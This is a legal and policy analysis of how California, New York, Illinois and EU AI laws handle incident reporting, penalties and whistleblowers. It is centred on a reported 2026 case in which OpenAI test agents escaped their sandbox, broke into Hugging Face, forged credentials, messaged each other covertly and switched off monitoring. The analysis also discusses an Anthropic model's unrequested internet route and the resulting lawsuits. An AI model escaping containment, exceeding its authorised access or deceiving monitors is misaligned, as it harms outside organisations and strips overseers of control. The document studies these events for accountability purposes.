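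The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that results in a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice gives signatories two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. Each deadline runs from when they learn that their model was involved.

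Reporting an incident to California does not make it public, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests and OES must anonymise and combine the incidents in its yearly report. Anyone can report an incident to OES, so Hugging Face could have reported the breach itself. OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

### California's definition of a critical safety incident

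The California Legislature listed four kinds of event:

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

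The deception clause applies even if no one is hurt. It sensibly excludes evaluations, in which developers deliberately test whether their models will deceive them. If developers had to report every deception found in these tests, OES would learn little from the reports and developers would have a reason to test less.

A test of Anthropic's Mythos model in April shows how the exclusion can be hard to apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a researcher challenged an early version of the model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then built a route to the wider internet that nobody had asked for. The test was clearly designed to elicit the breakout, but arguably not the route to the wider internet.

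SB 53's whistleblower provisions contain a second, slightly wider definition. It covers theft of a model's weights even if the theft damages only property, and the model need not be a frontier model. This definition helps determine which employees the provisions protect, namely those responsible for dealing with the risk of such incidents, but it does not widen the company's duty to report. A protected employee who has reasonable cause to think the company has wrongly failed to report an incident can tell the Attorney General without waiting for the company to reconsider.

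### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, and had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet, but they found a way out and searched for answers to the test.

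Starting on 11 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They then returned to OpenAI's network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

During training runs in May and June, before the breach, agents had reached the internet without permission and left messages for one another. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

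### Did the breach meet California's definition?

The breach fails the tests for weights and loss of control because no published account mentions a death or injury. Loss of control itself would be fairly easy to show, since OpenAI's agents spent days attacking another company before anyone at OpenAI knew. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that companies must generally report such events when they lead to "injuries or damages". That is too broad, since property damage alone does not satisfy either test.

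The catastrophic harm clause comes closer to applying. The kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk include carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. But nothing published suggests harm on the scale the definition requires, and a fall in a company's share value would not count as damage. A lawyer could argue that any harm from this kind of conduct is enough, though that reading is strained because the event that the law defines as the risk did not happen.

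The remaining type of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. KQED overlooked this clause when it wrote that California requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The clause excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception, so KQED also overstated the exclusion when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. In its first account of the breach, OpenAI (2026) said that the test prompts models to carry out advanced attacks and that it ran the test in a highly isolated environment. It wanted the agents to attack the targets it had given them without leaving that environment.

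OpenAI could reply, with some force, that the July test was meant to elicit attacks on security barriers and that the agents merely attacked the wrong ones. That argument does not apply to May and June, when agents got around the same kinds of restrictions during training, outside any evaluation.

It is harder to say whether the agents used "deceptive techniques", a term SB 53 does not define. They exploited software flaws, which does not deceive anyone, but they also forged administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's own systems, which is like showing a guard a forged pass. OpenAI could argue that the legislature meant models that mislead people, for example by lying to staff about what they are doing. However, the clause refers to subverting "controls or monitoring", and developers increasingly leave both to software, so deceiving software could count too.

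The last condition is that the behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI described the breach as an "unprecedented cyber incident" and a "warning shot", and said that without proper safeguards its models could take dangerous actions that nobody had directed. Those statements would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the risk had not materially increased. Its best counterargument is that the agents were pursuing the narrow goal of cheating on a test and did limited damage.

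The deception clause probably required OpenAI to report the incident. Under the act, courts should construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and according to its findings, incident reports should help the government respond when models develop dangerous new capabilities. A court could still disagree, particularly about "deceptive techniques", and might hesitate to fine a company over a term the legislature did not define. State officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

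If the duty applied, OpenAI had until 4 August to report, counting from the day it linked its agents to Hugging Face. It announced the event publicly well before then, but a blog post is not a report to OES, which must explain why the event qualifies. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. If the events during training also qualified, and the internal team's knowledge counted as the company's, the first deadline passed in June.

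### The same facts in New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's definition has the same four parts, so the answer there would also depend on the deception clause. The main difference is that New York has a shorter reporting deadline. Had the law been in force, OpenAI would have had to report by 23 July at the latest. New York's office can also make rules, including additional reporting requirements, so it may be able to require more information about events like this one without new legislation. California's OES has no comparable general power under SB 53.

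Illinois modeled its act on California's, and the same argument about deception would probably decide the case there. Two Illinois bodies would receive the report, including the Attorney General, who could sue if it were false or incomplete. In California, the Attorney General gets the report only if OES passes it on.

The EU rules would have been the most likely to require a report. OpenAI has signed the Code, which requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days. The deadline would have been 25 July. OpenAI could point out that the Act's own definition requires serious harm of a listed kind, and that a limited loss of private data may not qualify. But it would be odd for the Code to set a deadline for reporting cyberattacks if a signatory did not have to report one that its own models had carried out against another company.

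OpenAI might also argue that the Act does not cover a research model it never released. That argument is weaker because a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also directly involved. OpenAI says that Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Even if the breach was not a serious incident, it was at least a near miss, which could require OpenAI, as a signatory, to update its Model Report for Sol. The AI Office could not have done much about a late report in July, because the Commission could not yet enforce the rules.

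### What the public learned, and from whom

No AI safety law required any company to tell the public about the breach.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into its systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI | A different unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its models had carried out the Hugging Face attack |
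| 28 July | OpenAI | The agents had also accessed four accounts on four other services |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Its models had breached three outside organisations during tests |
| 5 August | OpenAI | The agents had coordinated through a secret message board |
| 26 August | OpenAI | A full technical report, including the events of May and June |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack before anyone had publicly identified the attacker. Its detection work also helped OpenAI. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials OpenAI's agents had used, Hugging Face had already done so. If the victim had been a smaller company with weaker security, the public might have heard about the attack much later or not at all.

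The only independent account of the incident is partial. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to analyse only the period from 7 to 13 July. The agreed dates exclude the unauthorised activity during training in May and June and most of the later attack on OpenAI's network, so outsiders depend largely on what OpenAI chose to publish about both.

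In late July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had not, though they may have had some. Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic's disclosure involved misconfigured evaluations going back to April, so its models had been involved in break-ins for up to three months before the public knew. A company that looks carefully for such incidents and publishes them will appear more dangerous than one that does neither.

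Officials in other states relied on the same voluntary statements. On 3 August, attorneys general from 15 states, none from California, New York or Illinois, wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve evidence. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), describes the breach almost entirely from press reports and the two companies' posts. The attorneys general had no frontier AI law to invoke, so they cited consumer protection and data privacy laws.

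### OpenAI's proposal to extend SB 53

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI was the first major AI developer to propose changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

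OpenAI asked for developers to be required to monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development. OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

That definition fits the Hugging Face breach and avoids the argument about deception. It also covers conduct that "could" have this result, so a developer would have to watch for near misses. But it would not cover agents that break into the developer's own network, as OpenAI's did after the attack on Hugging Face. The cybersecurity request might cover them, since OpenAI wants it to deal with models that get around internal controls.

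A company that monitors for break-ins could still detect one, stop it and tell nobody. The proposal would fix the problem the breach exposed only if the legislature also added such break-ins to the definition of a critical safety incident. Companies would then have to report them to OES within 15 days.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, welcomed the request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, and that it helps to have OpenAI say so. He also found the company's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, said that companies cannot complain about an irresponsible race while fighting reasonable rules, and noted that some companies had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

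Sources disagree on how strongly OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez says the company lobbied against it. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* notes that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom did not name the bill, and calls the new position a change of emphasis. In that letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to avoid duplicating federal and EU requirements, which was at least an argument against a separate state regime, even if it was not formal opposition to SB 53.

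Sceptics also questioned OpenAI's motives. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider observed that the company could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff and technology could create a regulatory "moat" that protects established companies from new competitors. He added that the safeguards might still be necessary.

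Kimura's concern is reasonable, because OpenAI's monitoring has proved expensive. But the legislature could largely avoid the problem by applying the monitoring duty only to large frontier developers, which can afford it. Reporting a break-in costs much less, so that duty could apply to every frontier developer, as SB 53's existing reporting duty does.

### What the legislature did

OpenAI published its request ten days before the legislative session ended on 31 August, which left little time to amend a bill. The legislature does not appear to have acted on the request. Mondaq's *California Closes Legislative Session With Significant AI And Privacy Developments* highlights new bills on subjects including workplace surveillance, chatbots and digital replicas, but no change to SB 53's incident rules. The two laws on AI auditors that Newsom signed in September do not change what developers must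 report.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told KQED in July that SB 53 was still a strong law but that the work was not finished. By September he was calling its failure to cover the breach a mistake, and Pho reports that he thought Newsom should have signed SB 1047. On 30 September, Newsom said that California had "to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership" and did not rule out calling a special session on AI, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

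The gap was still open in November. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists making sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents as one of California's remaining tasks. The legislature could do much of this by amending the deception clause, replacing "deceptive techniques" with any unauthorised circumvention of a developer's controls and limiting the exclusion to actions that the evaluators had authorised. A company in OpenAI's position would then find it much harder to argue that it did not have to report.

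## Penalties, investigations and lawsuits

California's legislature ended its 2026 session without changing SB 53's incident rules, but the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach on 16 November 2026 under California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. SB 53 would have given him weaker remedies, because its penalties are small and it does not expressly let a court order a developer to change its conduct.

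### Who can impose penalties, and how large they are

Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, and only large frontier developers have to pay them. A developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement the act forbids, fails to report a critical safety incident, or does not comply with its own framework. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity.

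New York copied this arrangement but raised the maximum penalty to $3 million for each violation after the first. Illinois also relies on its Attorney General. State officials have to go to court to make an unwilling developer pay.

The European Commission investigates providers of general-purpose AI models and can fine them directly under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules for these models, gives the Commission incomplete or misleading information, denies it access to a model or ignores a demand to reduce a risk. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The provider can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, lower or raise the fine.

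| Regime | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney General, in court | $1 million per violation | Published frameworks and transparency reports; employees' reports; subpoenaed records |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Attorney General, in court | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | As in California, plus what the new state office passes on |
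| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney General, in court | Civil penalties, for large developers only | As in California, plus incident reports and redacted audit reports |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Model Reports; binding requests for information; the Commission's own tests of a model |

Suppose the company in the biology example has an annual turnover of $20 billion. It releases its new model without the filters it promised, claims in the system card that they are in place, and leaves out the required summary of its risk assessments. These are three violations of SB 53, with a combined maximum penalty of $3 million, or 0.015% of turnover.

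In New York, the maximum would be $7 million if the second and third violations count as later ones. A court might reserve the higher figure for a company it had already penalised, which would keep the maximum at $3 million. In the EU, 3% of the company's $20 billion annual turnover would be $600 million, or about 11 days' turnover.

The €15 million figure matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million, since 3% of their turnover would be less than that. In Europe, an AI start-up with $40 million in yearly revenue could therefore be fined more than a third of that amount, while it could not be fined under the three state acts.

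These are maximums, and the Commission must keep any fine proportionate to the gravity and duration of the breach and take into account the provider's commitments under the Code of Practice. In California, the total penalty depends largely on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 does not specify. If the company ran its model without filters for 90 days, the Attorney General could argue for 90 violations and up to $90 million. The company would answer that it had made one decision, and the fact that the act sets no daily rate supports that argument.

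The gap between the two maximum penalties affects whether they can deter a breach. Say the new model would add 1% to the company's turnover, and the filters need another two months. Waiting would cost about $33 million in sales. A $1 million penalty would not outweigh that loss even if the company were certain to pay it, but a $600 million fine would, even if the chance of paying it were only about 6%. Bad publicity is a further deterrent in both places, but in California it probably has to be the main one.

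### California's case against OpenAI

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation controls. It is the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. In the caption, the state cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, but not SB 53.

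The first claim is that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that its testing created a public nuisance, which in California means harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the damage it could do to companies, public bodies and people online.

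Bonta's lawyers describe the July attack as "entirely foreseeable". They allege that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed weeks of signs that agents had escaped. They also say that OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI wrote in its published account that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The two versions may be compatible, since the alert may not have shown staff what the agents had done, but the difference matters for judging how well the monitoring worked.

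Beyond the Hugging Face allegations, the state says that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's summary of the complaint in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported the 80 cases and that nobody has confirmed each one as a cyberattack.

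OpenAI may have considered the other incidents too minor to publish or discovered some of them late, so the difference between 80 and 27 does not prove concealment. But Reuters reports that on 16 September the company published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised in it to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The state can reasonably ask why more than 50 incidents remained unpublished two months later.

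### Which statements the state calls misleading

In the opening paragraphs of the complaint, the state says OpenAI gave assurances that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in secure sandboxes. The state does not attribute these assurances there to a particular framework or system card, and it does not mention SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to the language of SB 53, but those policies may not be the company's statutory framework.

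Other allegations in the lawsuit bear on whether the breach was a critical safety incident, which remains unsettled. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes an allegation that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". The state also cites OpenAI's own report in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. If the state can prove its allegations, the earlier official view that the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold becomes harder to defend.

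### What the state wants and how OpenAI replied

The state asks the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and end the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return money or property it acquired unfairly, give up any profits from the misconduct, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half of what SB 53 allows for a single violation. But courts can count violations differently, for example by counting each misleading communication. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, under the Unfair Competition Law and a companion law on false advertising. If the court in this case found that one false assurance had reached a million people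 and counted each person as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant, though the court could set a much lower figure.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its continuing contact with the Attorney General's office.

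The complaint that OpenAI is being singled out has some basis, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during tests. This argument may help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, where a court has to decide whether the company behaved unreasonably. It does little against the deception claim, because other companies' failures do not make OpenAI's assurances more accurate.

The two sides also disagree about the investigation. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September. In October, Pusateri said OpenAI would give the office information about the incident and the company's response. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The state is still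 looking for evidence. It has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

No court had ruled on any of these allegations when IBTimes UK reported on the suit. Bonta repeated them in his newsletter later that week, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*.

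### Why Bonta may have chosen general law

Bonta has described what he thinks OpenAI did wrong, but he has not explained in his published comments why he chose these statutes. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him as saying that California demands "innovation that follows the law — no matter the product or the company". The California Attorney General's Office announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), which says the office is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. Neither comment rules out a later claim under SB 53. What follows is inferred from the laws themselves.

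The most likely reason is that both general laws let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which is what Bonta wants. Under SB 53, he could win on every claim and collect a few million dollars, but OpenAI could continue testing as before.

SB 53 would also have forced him to argue about definitions. To penalise OpenAI for not reporting the breach, he would have to show that exploiting software and forging credentials were "deceptive techniques". To penalise it for breaking its framework, he would have to find a promise in the Frontier Governance Framework that clearly covered research models under test, but much of that document concerns released models. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can instead compare what OpenAI told the public with what happened.

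The Unfair Competition Law, a general law, is also easier to use against false assurances than SB 53, which allows a good-faith defence. The state usually has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that the company meant to deceive anyone.

OpenAI and Anthropic distinguish their statutory frameworks from their voluntary policies, but that distinction makes no difference under the Unfair Competition Law. If OpenAI falsely told customers in a blog post or a voluntary policy that it tested models in secure sandboxes, the state can sue over that statement just as it could over one in the statutory framework.

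Bonta's choice has drawbacks. SB 53 specifies fairly precisely which documents a developer owes and when, whereas a company can only guess which tests a judge will consider a nuisance. The nuisance claim looks like the less certain of the two. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua. OpenAI can argue that this was a wrong against one company and a few of its customers. The state's answer is that agents that repeatedly escape endanger anyone with a connected computer. California courts have interpreted public nuisance broadly before, notably when they made paint manufacturers pay to deal with lead paint in homes.

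Bonta could still use a breach of SB 53 to support his existing claim. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and a breach of almost any other statute can count as an unlawful practice. If he does not use SB 53, a court may decide the first major state case about frontier AI safety without ruling on what it means to "comply with" a framework. That question has been open since the Midas Project's February allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex.

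Bonta may also be able to use a binding agreement he signed with OpenAI in 2025, when he cleared its restructuring. The agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relays this from Politico. An agreement with one company cannot replace a general law, but its terms do not depend on what OpenAI chooses to write in its framework.

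### The suit against five developers

Four days before Bonta filed his case, four advocacy organisations brought a wider one in the same court. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business was formerly xAI. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they make only one claim, under that law, and seek an injunction.

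They allege that AI agents have already broken the law without human direction. Besides the Hugging Face attack, they cite attempts to hack a university's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to paywalled vote data from the state of Georgia. They attribute the last two to Anthropic's models. They argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

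Bonta says that OpenAI falsely reassured the public about safety, while the advocacy groups mostly accept what the companies have said about danger and use it as evidence against the companies. The groups cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes very badly, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also quote Anthropic's warning, in its share registration documents, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

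Executives' warnings about the future are weak evidence that a company is breaking the law now, so the recorded break-ins probably matter more. Unlike Bonta, the groups are private plaintiffs, so under the Unfair Competition Law they must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct. Courts have accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff and resources to deal with a practice that harms its mission, but not if it did so only for the lawsuit. Only public officials can collect the $2,500 penalties.

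A company's lawyers could conclude from this suit that it should write less about risk, since a frank system card gives opponents more to quote. That would work against laws that depend on disclosure. But saying less is also risky when an Attorney General is suing over assurances that left out known problems. A developer that says plainly what its tests could not establish is in a better position against a claim like Bonta's, even if it is slightly more exposed to one like the groups'.

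### Federal and other state actions

In September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The FTC has no frontier AI statute to enforce, but federal law lets it act against unfair or deceptive practices. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek an order, and then penalties if the company breaks it.

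Other states have used the same kind of general law. On 24 August, Alabama announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). According to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*, the 15 states that had written to OpenAI earlier that month also asked it to halt the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI could refuse because the letter was not a legal order.

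Florida sued OpenAI before California did, over ChatGPT's effects on children and other users. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, covering deceptive practices, negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. The penalty sections of the three frontier laws would not allow this, since they apply to developers. Eight states filed suits in October over similar harms to ChatGPT users. These cases concern a product already on sale, so the courts will say little about frameworks or pre-release testing, but a ruling on whether an AI system can be a public nuisance could influence the California case.

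### The Commission's first requests

The European Commission issued its first binding requests for information in August 2026, soon after it gained its new powers. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for supplying incorrect information. A request does not mean that the Commission has found or suspects a breach.

The Commission's power to demand information is considerably stronger than California's. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered a Californian subpoena with blog posts and redacted letters. To get a fuller answer, his office has to ask a court to compel one, and SB 53 adds no penalty for an incomplete answer. The Commission can fine a provider solely for giving incomplete information in response to a binding request, up to the same maximum as for an unsafe model. For the company with $20 billion in turnover, that maximum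 is again $600 million.

If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can test the model and require access through the programming interface or source code. It can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if the tests raise serious and substantiated concern. It may also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can offer binding commitments to end the matter, as companies often do in competition cases.

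It is unclear whether the AI Office will use the later steps. To do so, it has to decide whether a company's own level of acceptable risk is defensible, and the company can challenge a large fine in court for years. Requests for information are quicker and take fewer resources. They may also produce much of the benefit, because a company needs to have reasons for its decisions if it must explain them under threat of a fine.

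### How enforcers learn of a breach

Anyone can spot some violations from published documents, such as a framework that omits a required topic or a transparency report that is late. But to prove that a company skipped a promised test, an official normally needs internal records or information from an employee.

The OpenAI case instead began with announcements by the two companies, and Bonta's office learned of the 80 incidents only by investigating. In the EU, the AI Office also routinely receives Model Reports. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the office, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a systemic risk.

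Employees are likely to be the first to know about a danger or a violation. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish these employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It applies even if the employee is wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe the information showed such a violation or danger.

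Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly updates to the company's officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. If the employee wins, the court can order the company to pay their legal fees.

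Critics object that these rules protect too few people. If a company's agents get onto the internet during training, as OpenAI's did in May, the rules protect a security analyst whose job is to manage such risks, but may not protect a training engineer who notices strange traffic in the logs, even though the engineer might see the problem weeks earlier. Contractors and outside evaluators are also unprotected because they are not employees.

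An older California law fills part of this gap by protecting any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected violation of state or federal law. The engineer could therefore safely report that the company had skipped a test promised in its framework. The engineer has much less protection when the company is doing something dangerous that breaks no rule, which could be common under SB 53 because each company sets its own thresholds.

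New York's frontier act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law may protect more people than California's special rules. The labour law covers employees, former employees and many individual contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety as well as reports of violations of law. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It extends to contractors, shareholders, trainees and job applicants, but only for reports of breaches of EU law.

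California could extend SB 53's whistleblower protection to all employees and contractors of frontier developers without much risk. The usual argument for covering only safety staff is that others may misunderstand what they see and reveal trade secrets. This would be a serious concern if SB 53 protected disclosures to the press, but it protects only reports to officials and to people inside the company, who can easily dismiss a mistaken one. The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI asked it not to retaliate against employees who report potentially unlawful or harmful conduct, and did not limit the request to safety staff.

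## Overlap between states, the EU and the federal government

From 2027, a large developer whose model is involved in a serious incident may have to report it to five bodies: California's OES, New York's new office, two Illinois authorities and the EU's AI Office. It will also need frameworks and model reports that satisfy each regime. The developer can use mostly the same text for all of them, because the laws rarely contradict one another. But if that text covers everything the EU requires, California's Attorney General will have more to enforce.

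### One framework for California and the EU

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that developers may copy and fill in. METR based the August version mainly on the EU Code. In November it added SB 53's requirements and colour-coded the text by origin, so comparing the two versions roughly shows how much work SB 53 adds for a company that already follows the Code. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either regime and does not believe that its measures would reduce risks to an acceptable level.

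| Part of the template | Can one text serve both regimes? | What METR did |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers and safeguards | Yes | Kept the Code's measurable tiers, which also cover California's topic of capability thresholds |
| Yearly review of the framework | Yes | Kept the Code's 12-month review, which meets SB 53's requirement too |
| Report on each model | Yes, with small additions | Added the release date, languages, kinds of output and restrictions on use |
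| Publication | Only if the company publishes more than the Code requires | Replaced summaries with the full documents, apart from redactions |
| Risk from internal use | No | Wrote a new section for California |

The Code's Model Report already contains the risk assessments, results and details of outside evaluators that California requires a large developer to summarise. METR also uses the Code's triggers for updating a Model Report to decide when a changed model needs a new transparency report in California. A company that did the same would commit to more than California requires, because the triggers include new tools and new ways of building the model into products.

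The rules on publication changed most between METR's August and November versions. In the August version, the developer publishes at most summaries. In the November version, it publishes its framework and model reports and redacts them only for the reasons SB 53 allows. METR also suggests asking an independent expert whether the redactions are appropriate, though neither regime requires this.

SB 53 does not specify what a summary of internal risk should contain, so METR proposes that it cover how many staff can use each unreleased model, what work the models do, how much they speed up research, and any security breaches. The developer would send this summary to OES and the AI Office every three months. METR reads the Commission's guidelines as applying the AI Act to an internal model if it comes from the same initial training run as a model on the EU market. This argument is simpler than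 the one from recital 97, but it would not cover a model that comes from a separate run and is never released.

METR merged the two sets of incident deadlines into one list, but most of the deadlines are longer than the 72 hours New York will allow. A company can most easily cover the three states by following New York's standard, which requires more detail and faster reports. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, leaves New York out of its comparison because the state's law is so similar to California's.

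### Conflicts between the regimes

A company can comply with both California and EU rules on secrecy, where the two seem to conflict most obviously. California requires it to publish a framework that the EU's Code mostly lets it keep private, but the Code does not require secrecy, so publishing breaks no EU rule. Similarly, OES must keep the internal-use summaries confidential, but SB 53 does not stop a developer from publishing its own.

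National security secrecy could cause a more serious problem. If a US agency tested a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons and classified the results, the company could not send them to the AI Office. The company would still comply with both the Code and SB 53, because the Code allows it to withhold what national security laws forbid it to share, and SB 53 allows redactions on similar grounds. But the AI Office would have to judge the nuclear risk without the results of the most relevant test.

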